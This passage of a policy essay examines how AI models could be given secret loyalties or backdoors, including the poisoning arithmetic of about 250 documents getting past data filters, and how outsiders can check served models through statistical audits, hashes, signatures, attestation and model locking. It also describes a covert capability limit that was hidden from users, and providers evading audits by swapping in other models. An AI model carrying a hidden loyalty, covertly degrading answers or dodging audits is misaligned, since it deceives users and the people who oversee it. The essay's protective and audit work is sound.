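Leaders could also keep the most capable models for themselves. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. A chief executive might demand an unmonitored version on grounds of productivity or legal liability, and employees would find it hard to refuse. A small group with far better AI help in strategy, hacking and weapons design than anyone else might not need loyal AI inside the government or army.

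All of this depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in such fields. In April 2025, many researchers and industry leaders thought that plausible within five or ten years. Both kinds of loyalty also require governments or armies to hand important work to AI. Solving the technical problem of making AI follow instructions would not remove the danger, because the AI would follow a coup leader's instructions too.

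This scenario is speculative. Nobody has staged such a coup, and xAI says that Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's views, the best-known hint of a hidden loyalty, was an accident. But the AI capabilities it would require look less remote than they did in 2025. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) cites OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months. Christiano's own estimate is several months to several years. Military use is harder to predict, because an army might insist on an independent way to switch its weapons off.

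A company's owner could already want something like the chatbot that lobbies officials, which requires neither superhuman AI nor an army. Most of the checks that Forethought proposes would help against it. I think this risk is a better reason to adopt them soon than the coup scenario, which depends on several uncertain steps.

### From sabotage to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model work badly, from subversion, which makes it work for someone else. They divide subversion into three kinds:

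| Attack | Example | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | The model becomes less capable or wastes computing power | Fairly easy, because its test scores or speed get worse |
| Systematic bias | The model favours one government in many of its answers | Fairly easy, by asking it many political questions |
| Basic backdoor | The model writes insecure code when it sees a particular phrase | Hard, because it behaves normally without the phrase |
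| Sophisticated secret loyalty | The model looks for ways to help one actor in any situation | Hardest, because the model may scheme to hide its aims |

They judged that current models lacked the abilities needed for a sophisticated secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses a broader definition that includes simpler dispositions, and reports that researchers can already train these into openly available models as demonstrations. Questioning a model may not reveal a hidden loyalty. But a loyalty must have a beneficiary, so investigators can list the people and organisations most likely to want one, starting with the developer's own executives, and check whether the model treats them differently from comparable people.

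Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers in their weights). The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant, even though larger models train on more text. Banerjee and Aarne take this to suggest that models of any size are vulnerable. That is plausible, but the leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether poisoned public text could produce a sophisticated loyalty.

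The same finding shows why filtering the data is not enough. The 250 documents contained about 290,000 tokens, or fragments of text. If a filter caught 99.9% of the poison, an attacker would have to supply 1,000 times as much, or about 290 million tokens. That is still only 0.0003% of the 100 trillion training tokens that Banerjee and Aarne assume for a very large model. A chief executive might not have to defeat the filter at all, because they could tell staff to let the material through.

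### Rules and controls inside the company

Forethought recommends that developers publish rules on legitimate use, both in their documents on model behaviour and in their contracts with governments. Under these rules, AI systems would follow the law. They would also refuse to help anyone evade a company's security or insert a secret loyalty, a rule that is needed because inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal.

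A company can adopt or drop such a policy faster than a legislature can pass or repeal a law. In the lobbying example, a published ban would give an engineer a reason to refuse the order and would make the order a breach of a public promise, though it would not physically prevent the change. The ban would be hard to word, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal, and a model that refused every doubtful request would be much less useful.

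Forethought also wants access controls that bind the most senior executives. Anyone using a model without its usual safeguards would have to do so through a system that logs and monitors the work, or get permission from several people. A company could go further and never train a model without those safeguards. But technical staff often retrain models during ordinary research, and any retraining could produce a version that breaks the rules. Forethought says this problem needs more research.

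A fingerprint of the weights, taken as soon as training ended, would expose later tampering. At least one copy should be kept outside the company, where the chief executive cannot order anyone to replace it. The fingerprint would not expose a change the chief executive ordered before training finished, because the fingerprinted weights would already include it.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping training datasets in storage that nobody can overwrite, with copies in different places, and requiring more than one person to authorise changes. The company would log every filter and edit, and record where the data came from, including the web address and date for public text and the model that generated any AI-written text. Staff would also plant known bad samples from time to time to check that the filters still caught them.

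With these records, an investigator in the lobbying example might find that, a week before training, someone had added 5,000 conversations about the bill at the request of the chief executive's office. Without the records, the investigator would have only the finished weights. A snapshot of the model at every training step would be even better evidence, but Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that storing so much data is not yet practical.

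Forethought concedes that a determined leader could abolish many of these measures. Its best answer is that many people who abuse power are opportunists. Someone who would misuse an unmonitored model if one were already available might not cancel an audit, replace the head of security and delete a log to get one, especially since each step would give someone else a reason to ask questions.

### Auditors who can say no

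An alignment audit is a search for hidden objectives in a model. Forethought recommends that outside auditors see the model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code and its history. If a company refuses, the fallback is to give an internal team full access and outside auditors less. This is a poor substitute when the chief executive is the suspect, because the chief executive can dismiss the internal team.

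Outside auditors can also be captured by the companies they audit. Banerjee and Aarne mention Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, as an example of concentrated power without accountability. Its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from it. An auditor of an AI developer may depend on that developer for its fees, its access and perhaps the AI tools it needs to examine a model more advanced than any other.

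Auditors are still worth having despite the risk of capture, but that risk is a good reason to change who hires them. An independent body could choose the auditor, fix the fee in advance and guarantee that the conclusions are published. Anthropic's trust already has a say in choosing some reviewers. Employing two auditors who do not share their work would cost more, but the chief executive would then have to win over both.

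### Several users and several suppliers

Another proposal is to give more people access to the most capable AI, so that no small group has it alone. Forethought would divide access by type of ability:

- Employees and auditors would share the ability to do AI research, so that nobody could create a secret loyalty that the others lacked the tools to detect.
- People who protect critical computer systems would get powerful hacking tools before anyone else, and several parties would monitor how they used them.
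- Help with strategy would go to the public where that was safe, and otherwise at least to staff, auditors and all political parties.
- Weapons research would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee it.

Wider access conflicts with the advice to give as few people as possible access to dangerous models. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview supports that advice. The paper accepts that wider access makes leaks more likely, but argues that the worst arrangement is for exactly one actor to have a dangerous ability. This argument seems right for research and strategy, but is less convincing for hacking tools, because a single careless user could do a great deal of damage.

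Customers can protect themselves by buying from several suppliers. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the US government buy models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that officials use one model to check another's work. An official who asked three models about the regulation bill might notice that only one kept raising objections. For weapons, Forethought adds that the suppliers must not all rely on the same AI. If two drone makers designed their products with one developer's model, a loyalty in that model could affect both companies' drones.

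### OpenAI's board and safety committee

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its Safety and Security Committee, led by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, has the final say on releasing new models, including Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report. No refusal by the committee has become public. Because this power covers releases, an order to edit the system prompt of a model already in use might never reach the committee.

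In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not make the dismissal last when employees and investors wanted him to stay.

The episode also showed how much power employees had, and in another dispute they might have used it against the chief executive. They would lose that power if AI could do their jobs, so Forethought recommends keeping people involved in AI development even after a company could replace them.

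Christiano, who joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Having a director who will say this publicly is useful. Christiano also thinks outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. The committee could help by publishing how often it delays releases or attaches conditions to them.

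### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has given some of its stockholders' usual power to a separate body, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as having five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees elect their own successors. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. In October, Kahn (2026) reported the appointment of the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

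The trustees' main power is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. The trustees do not approve changes to Claude. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors.

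Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the Trust can also stop company decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's charter before the share sale, describes a more limited power. The company must notify the Trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the Trust can try to stop them through its directors. The trust agreement was not public at the time.

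A board majority can also be lost when a seat is left unfilled. When loops wrote in early October, the Trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one had been empty since May. That left three Trust directors and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. If the chief executive had ordered a harmful change to Claude and the board had split between those two groups, the order would have stood.

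The Trust's critics worry more about who can overrule it. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), its outside lawyers explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders opposed. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust under the newer terms.

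It is reasonable to have some way of overruling the trustees, since five people whom nobody could remove would also concentrate power. But this limits what the Trust can do about an order from the company's leaders. The Trust is a fairly good check on a chief executive acting alone, but a weak one if the other founders and most of the staff support the chief executive.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is the chief executive's sister and sits on the board's nominating and governance committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require that committee to be independent, which is one of the usual restraints on management. The Trust was also designed to restrain management, but its control of the board exempts Anthropic from this requirement, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explained.

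The Trust has appointed directors, but there is no public case of it blocking management or, as of mid-August, requesting an outside review. Its first real test may come from investors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales and that several of its suppliers bought stock.

### Employees who report an order

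Directors and trustees can refuse an order only if they hear about it, and an employee may be the only person able to tell them. California's SB 53 prohibits AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with authority over them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

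These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, and they do not cover disclosures to a journalist or an outside research group. An engineer told to slant an AI system's answers about a bill would probably not qualify, because no catastrophe is involved and the engineer may not work on safety. Other laws protect people who report crimes, but they are little help if the order is legal.

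Legal protection may also come too late to prevent fear. The safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* in October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them. In it, they told the company's safety committee and two other oversight bodies that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also denied being the source of a press leak and asked for clear rules on working with outside experts. This is one side's account of a disputed dismissal, so it is better evidence of the mood among safety staff than of OpenAI's reasons for dismissing the three.

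Forethought suggests that AI systems could also alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. This would be valuable if AI had replaced most of the people who might otherwise speak up. But the company would train the system that sends these alerts, and an executive could order changes to that system as well.

### Why state control may not help

Governments could make these checks compulsory, so that a chief executive could not drop them. But Forethought counts heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. It advises against merging AI development into a single national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project would have no rivals able to audit its models, and a secret loyalty in its AI could affect every agency that used it.

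According to Forethought, existing checks on government use of AI are weak. AI companies often cannot see what agencies do with their models, because contracts forbid them to keep the data, and legislators often lack the access or expertise to find out. In the United States, the main rule on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive that the government could withdraw at any time.

In 2025, Forethought hoped that contracts would restrain governments, since neither side can rewrite a contract alone. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows the limits of that idea, because a government can still punish a supplier for not changing its terms.

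Dividing oversight between parts of the government is more promising. Forethought's proposals for the United States include logging the government's use of AI in records it must keep by law, sending warnings of suspicious behaviour to courts or congressional committees, and letting whistleblowers in national security agencies speak to Congress. These rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, which Forethought acknowledges is a serious drawback when rival states are adopting it too.

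Governments should also separate the power to inspect a model from the power to change it. An inspector who found the lobbying chatbot could publish the finding and ask a court to stop the company from using it, but would have no authority to replace its answers with ones the government preferred.

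## Served models: how outsiders can check what is running

An inspector who approves a chatbot needs to know whether the company keeps running the version that passed. Customers have the same problem, because a developer who pins a dated version of a model only specifies its name, and the provider decides which file to run.

Outsiders can compare a model's answers over time without help from the company, but they may miss a rare change. A company can also use cryptography to prove which file or program it is running. That proof is far more exact, but the company has to cooperate, and outsiders have to trust whoever controls the keys and the hardware.

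### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

By mid-2023 many users were convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 the same questions. On one task, deciding whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to four because the June version no longer wrote out its reasoning, even when prompted to.

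The first edition of the study tested 500 numbers, all prime. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested 500 composite numbers as well. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could really do the task, and testing only primes had made a change in the model's usual answer look like a collapse in ability. They distinguished a model's capability, which comes from its long initial training and changes little, from its behaviour, which later fine-tuning can change a great deal.

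The figures above come from the revised study, which tested 500 primes and 500 composites. Accuracy still dropped, but these composites were easier than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor chose, which had no factor below 30. About two-thirds of the composites in the study's range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that labeled those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. GPT-4 may not have used this shortcut, but its score is weak evidence that it could ever test for primes.

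Both sides agreed that the behaviour had changed, and such a change can break software built on a model. But OpenAI had given the two versions different dates, so the study measured a change that customers could anticipate. To find an unannounced change, someone has to repeatedly test the model served under the same name.

### How many answers a test needs

Models choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged model can answer the same question differently on different days. Suppose a model used to answer "yes" to a customer's standard question 70% of the time, and the customer wants to know whether the rate has fallen to 60%. The number of answers needed from each version is

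*n* = (1.96√(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84√(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / 0.1² ≈ 356.

Here 0.65 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. Detecting a smaller change takes many more answers, about 1,377 per version to tell 70% from 65%.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares whole passages of text, because counting one answer to one question discards most of the information in a reply. The auditor sends about 25 prompts to both a commercial service and a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten replies per prompt from each source. The test lines up pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match.

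Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match at 20 positions on average, two from the service match at 22, and a mixed pair, with one reply from each, matches at 18. The distance between the two sources is then 20 + 22 − (2 × 18), or 6. If both sources were running the same model, mixed pairs would match at about as many positions as other pairs, and the distance would be close to zero. To test whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than one shuffle in 100 gives a distance at least that large, the auditor can flag the service at the 1% level.

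In simulations, the method had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. It could also usually detect that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code, even with prompts unrelated to code, because the fine-tuning had changed the model's other answers too.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single provider. The endpoints covered four of Meta's Llama models, which nine companies were selling access to in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 endpoints as different from the weights Meta had released. With a false alarm rate of 1%, 31 endpoints running Meta's weights should produce about 0.3 flags, so chance explains very little of this result. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On one measure, its version of a small Llama model was as far from Meta's original as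 GPT-3.5 Turbo was, an entirely different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The paper discloses a conflict of interest: Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. It adds that no provider saw the results before publication.

A flag can result from a bug or from arithmetic that uses less compute, so it doesn't prove deceit. The audit also needed Meta's weights, which anyone can download. No outsider has a trusted copy of Claude or of the models behind ChatGPT. An auditor can detect a change in those models by comparing this month's answers with last month's, but can't tell whether last month's model was the one the company had tested.

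### Checking every hour

Some services return each token (a word or part of a word) with the probabilities the model gave to it and to a few alternatives. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap test that uses these probabilities. A program sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the logarithms of the probabilities.

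These numbers vary even when the model hasn't changed, partly because each request shares a chip with other users' requests. The test therefore averages the numbers over several earlier replies and several later ones, takes the typical gap between the two sets of averages, and shuffles the replies between the two groups to check whether chance could explain the gap.

To measure the new test's sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models. The gap was larger for an altered version than for an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, against 67.0% for Model Equality Testing. The new test used ten replies from each version, while Model Equality Testing used 250. The new test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

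They then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Six of those providers ran 147 of the endpoints, and the test found 36 likely changes among them, a little over one per endpoint per year. Each could have been a new weights file, an edited system prompt or a different kind of chip, and the test can't distinguish between these. It is best suited to pinned versions, which should not change, so any alarm is a reason to ask the provider for an explanation.

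The method works only if the provider returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, only 23% of reachable endpoints did so, and any of them could stop. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using "border inputs", prompts for which two next words are almost equally likely. A slight change in the model alters which word is more likely, so the auditor sees a different word. They found such prompts for most of the endpoints they tried, and their test costs about a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

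### Services that swap models on some requests

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several ways a dishonest provider can adapt to being tested. The provider can recognise an auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model, mix the genuine model's replies with those of a cheaper one, or stop returning probabilities.

Most tests are weaker when a provider mixes genuine replies with those of a cheaper model, because the genuine replies make the substitution harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a method meant to withstand this mixing. The auditor uses a trusted copy of the model to score each reply, then ranks that reply against the copy's typical replies. If the service runs only the claimed model, the ranks should spread evenly, while a cheaper model's ranks tend to cluster.

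Honest providers run the same model on different chips and with different software, so a very sensitive test may wrongly flag all of them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) checked 26 honest endpoints from two families of models and kept false alarms within its limit. With a few hundred requests, its test could also detect a provider that answered 10% of requests with a substitute model. The requests cost a few cents, but the auditor again needs a copy of the genuine weights to score the replies.

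Substitution is a particular worry with unofficial resellers, which *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) calls "shadow APIs". They sell access to well-known closed models without publicly documenting where their answers come from. The study audited 24 endpoints directly and reported a substitution only where the replies carried the fingerprint of another specific model. That standard is reasonable for an accusation, but an endpoint that passes may still not be serving the advertised model. Researchers who measure a model's safety through such a reseller may therefore be publishing results about a different model.

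All these tests work best when a change affects a fair share of ordinary requests. If a hidden behaviour appears on one request in a million, 10,000 random prompts have only a 1% chance (1 − 0.999999^10,000) of triggering it. An auditor would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance, and a secret trigger phrase might never appear in random prompts.

Retraining a model to add such a behaviour usually changes its other answers slightly too, so hourly checks might still show that something had changed, though not what. But a filter or code that acts on only one subject leaves all the other answers unchanged.

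### Fable 5 and the invisible safeguard

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. In one paragraph, Anthropic disclosed that it would make Fable less effective when someone asked for help building the most advanced language models, for example with training infrastructure. According to the card, as quoted by Willison (2026), these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

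Anthropic could weaken the answers by rewriting the user's prompt, adding a small set of extra trained weights, or using "steering vectors", numbers that shift a model's internal state while it runs. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. When Fable's other new safeguards detected a risky request about biology or hacking, they openly passed it to a less capable model.

Researchers were angry within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted Jeremy Howard's objection that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. The company backed down the day after the release. Its statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one can be narrower and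 ready sooner. Anthropic called its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

Anthropic's own documents confirm the complaint. The company has removed the original paragraph, but an 11 June changelog entry in its *System Card* (2026) records the replacement of the safeguard's first version. A later section still describes that version as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Anthropic's apps now send flagged requests to Claude Opus and show the user a notice naming the model. API developers get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to have another model answer.

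Anthropic had a serious reason for the restriction, since it feared speeding up rivals that might have weaker protections. Its terms also already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models. These points justify refusing such requests much more strongly than they justify giving a paying customer a worse answer and letting them think it was Fable's best.

People learned of the safeguard because Anthropic had documented it. An audit would probably have missed it. It would have affected about three in 10,000 ordinary requests, and each would still have received a plausible reply. An auditor who already suspected something could have sent hundreds of questions about training infrastructure, but the public had no unweakened copy of Fable to compare the answers with.

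A check on the weights file could also have missed the change, because neither a rewritten prompt nor a steering vector alters that file. The file would have matched the approved copy exactly while the model gave deliberately worse answers. To rule this out, a company would have to prove what the whole system was running.

### Hashes and signatures

Cryptographic checks start with a file's hash, or fingerprint. A common method, SHA-256, reduces a file of any size to 32 bytes.

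Outsiders can't calculate the hash of a closed model because they don't have the file, but the company can publish the hash as a commitment. If OpenAI published the hash of each version on the day that version went into service, it could not later give a court or an auditor an altered file and pass it off as the original.

A matching hash proves only that two files are the same, not that the model behaves well.

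Because a hash does not show who approved a file, the company also signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the corresponding public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. A server can refuse to load a model without a valid signature.

One stolen key would defeat this, so some systems require signatures from several keyholders. Suppose an AI company gives keys to three of its executives, an outside auditor and a trustee, and its servers accept a model that any three of them have signed. No one with only one key can release a model, but the three executives can release one together without the outsiders' agreement. If the servers required four signatures, at least one outsider would have to agree.

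That protection slows approval somewhat. If each of the five keyholders responds within an hour 90% of the time, independently of the others, at least three will do so 99.1% of the time, at least four 91.9%, and all five 59.0%. Requiring four seems reasonable for new models, as long as the company can return to an already signed version without asking the keyholders again.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has turned these ideas into a standard for signing models. It released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025. A model usually arrives as a folder containing several files of weights, along with other files for settings and for dividing text into tokens. The tool takes a hash of every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Before loading the model, the recipient uses the tool to recalculate the hashes and check the signature.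 Covering the whole folder matters because someone could change how a model behaves by editing only its settings.

Developers can sign with a key they keep themselves or use Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore checks the signer's identity, for instance through an email account, issues a certificate that lasts only minutes, and records the signature in a public log. This leaves no long-lived key to steal. A thief who took over the account could still sign, but the real owner could notice the signature in the log.

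Signing works well for a hospital that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers. Someone chatting with a model on a company's servers never receives the model's files, so they have nothing to verify. A signature also stays valid after someone discovers a flaw in the model, so an attacker could bring back the old version without forging anything, unless the server also checks a current list of approved versions.

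### A model that changed halfway through a test

Even someone who runs a model on their own machine can lose track of which file is producing the answers. In *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) describe how this happened to them while they were comparing language models that explain security flaws in computer code. They ran the models on an Apple laptop with Ollama, a popular program for running models locally.

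When Ollama first loaded two of the models, it converted them to a newer format and switched to the new weights files without anyone requesting a change. For each model, it used the old file to answer the first requests and the new one for the rest. One of the new files was byte-for-byte identical to the weights of the researchers' reference model, so for much of that run they were comparing a model with itself.

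Their testing software recorded each model's hash only at the start, so their original report listed files that were no longer in use. They now check the hash again after testing each model and treat any results as exploratory if the file has changed. In later experiments, they plan to record the hash before and after every request and exclude a reply if the hash differs or is missing.

This accident on one laptop shows that a hash is evidence only about the moment when someone computes it. A company that checks its weights only at launch could serve a different file for months without knowing. A single accident can't show how often this happens in commercial services.

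### Logs that outsiders can check

To find out when a file changed, an investigator needs a record that the company can't quietly rewrite. In a hash-chained log, like the one in Akhtyamov's credit simulation, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 501.

The owner of the log could get round this by altering entry 500 and then recalculating every later entry, which would make the new chain consistent. But anyone outside who holds a copy of a recent hash could detect the change, because the rewritten chain would end in a different hash. If the company keeps the log private, only people it allows to look can detect tampering, and only if one of them kept a copy.

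Checking one entry in a long chain can mean working through thousands of others. A Merkle tree makes this much faster by combining the hashes in pairs. In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the log's operator hashes each entry, combines the hashes of A and B into one hash and those of C and D into another, then combines those two into a single "root". To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier hashes C, uses the supplied hashes to recalculate the root, and checks whether it matches the published one.

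Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof that an entry is present. A log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries has 20 levels of pairing, so the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each. A phone can download and check those 640 bytes almost instantly. The complete list of hashes would take up about 34 megabytes.

A dishonest operator might still show one root to the public and another to a particular user. Independent "witnesses" can prevent this by comparing the roots they receive and signing only one history. Web browsers already rely on public logs like these to expose fraudulent website certificates.

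An AI company could record the hash of every new weights file, system prompt, filter and router in a public log. Outsiders would then see when any of these changed, even if the company didn't publish the contents the way xAI published its prompts. The log wouldn't prevent changes, and by itself it wouldn't show that the servers were running the listed versions.

### Attestation and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

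Attestation lets a user's device check a server's software against the public log. When the server starts up, a protected part of its chip hashes the software as it loads, then signs the hash with a key built into the hardware. The device can ask for this signed statement and compare the hash with the log. It can also send a new random number for the chip to sign, which prevents the server from reusing an old statement.

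Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is the best-known use of this for AI. It handles requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone. In outline, a request goes through these steps:

1. Apple finishes a new version of the server software and adds its hash to a public log to which it can only add entries.
2. Each server starts up, and its chip signs a statement of what it is running.
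3. The user's iPhone receives statements from several servers and checks that the software each one names is in the log.
4. The iPhone encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.
5. One of them answers and then deletes the data.

The iPhone encrypts each request only for servers running listed software, so other servers can't read it. Apple has also promised to release the software for inspection within 90 days of listing it. It gives researchers a program for running the software on their own Macs, and offers up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws.

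Apple also makes it difficult to change the model for just one person, the kind of change that statistical tests are worst at finding. Requests pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address, and the system that assigns servers has no information identifying the user. Someone who wanted to give a journalist a doctored model would struggle to direct that journalist to the server running it without risking exposure to everyone else.

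Apple built the system to protect privacy and can still replace the software or the model at any time. It must record each new version in the log, but it doesn't need anyone outside the company to approve it. Inspectors may need weeks to examine software that is already answering requests. Experts can read the code for signs that it stores private data, but they can't read a model's weights in the same way for signs of bias.

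Apple also controls nearly every part of the arrangement. It designs the chips, runs the servers and the log, and writes the iPhone software that does the checking. It could in principle send out an iPhone update that skipped the check. Researchers study those updates closely, so this would be risky, but users still have to trust the company that the system is supposed to restrain. An app written independently of the company whose servers it checks would be a stronger safeguard.

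The approach doesn't suit every AI product. When Grok replies in public on X, the request comes from X's own servers, so a reader's phone cannot block it. Attestation would be more useful to a business customer. The lender in Akhtyamov's study could not see whether a developer had replaced the model behind its credit check. A signed statement with every decision could show this, provided that it covered the weights, the instructions and any code that steers the model.

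Some cryptographers want to avoid trusting the hardware at all. A company can produce a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular answer, and anyone can check the proof. In 2024 Gao and colleagues considered these methods too slow for language models, citing a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. Researchers have since made such proofs faster, but attestation adds far less work to each request.

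### Locking a model with several keys

A log and an attestation let outsiders see a change, and some researchers propose giving outsiders the keys to the model so that they can also stop one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes "model locking" as part of a plan for pausing dangerous AI development. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training. The developer could train and test the model on those chips but could not run it elsewhere without a decryption key from a regulator, an international body or a group of safety evaluators. In a multiparty version, several of these would have to release the model jointly.

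Applied to updates, this would give the keyholders a veto. OpenAI or Anthropic could finish a new version but could not run it on its public servers until, say, four of five keyholders agreed. Even then, the weights would have to stay inside protected chips, because a developer with an ordinary decrypted copy could alter and redeploy it without the keyholders' approval.

The proposal depends on technology that needs one to five years of research, according to an estimate cited by Al Ramiah and colleagues. They acknowledge that it does not prevent a developer from misusing its own model internally. The keyholders would have to judge a new model mostly from test results, which might come from the company. They could also delay an urgent repair, although the company could keep earlier versions unlocked for emergencies. A government with the only key could decide alone which models the public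 may use, which is a good reason to prefer several keyholders in different institutions.

Model locking would also not have prevented most of the changes that caused trouble in 2025 and 2026. An employee could still have edited Grok's system prompt, and Anthropic could still have weakened Fable's answers with a rewritten prompt. To prevent such changes, the lock would have to cover the instructions and surrounding code as well as the weights. Keyholders would then have to approve changes every day, and would probably soon do so out of habit.

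In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI models while they are in use. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial service, but Ansari finds this encouraging only where the company running the model cooperates and its users are not especially capable attackers. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The threats Ansari considers also include a deployer that subverts attestation or lies about which model it is serving. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) favours attestation built into chips but lists older hardware among the difficulties, since data centres won't replace millions of working chips at once.

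Every attestation depends on a signing key inside a chip and on the manufacturer that vouches for that key. Someone who extracted such a key, or persuaded the manufacturer to vouch for a false one, could make an altered server look genuine to every customer. Buyers can reduce this risk by using chips from more than one manufacturer, paying independent laboratories to take sample chips apart, and continuing to test the model's answers even when the signatures are valid.
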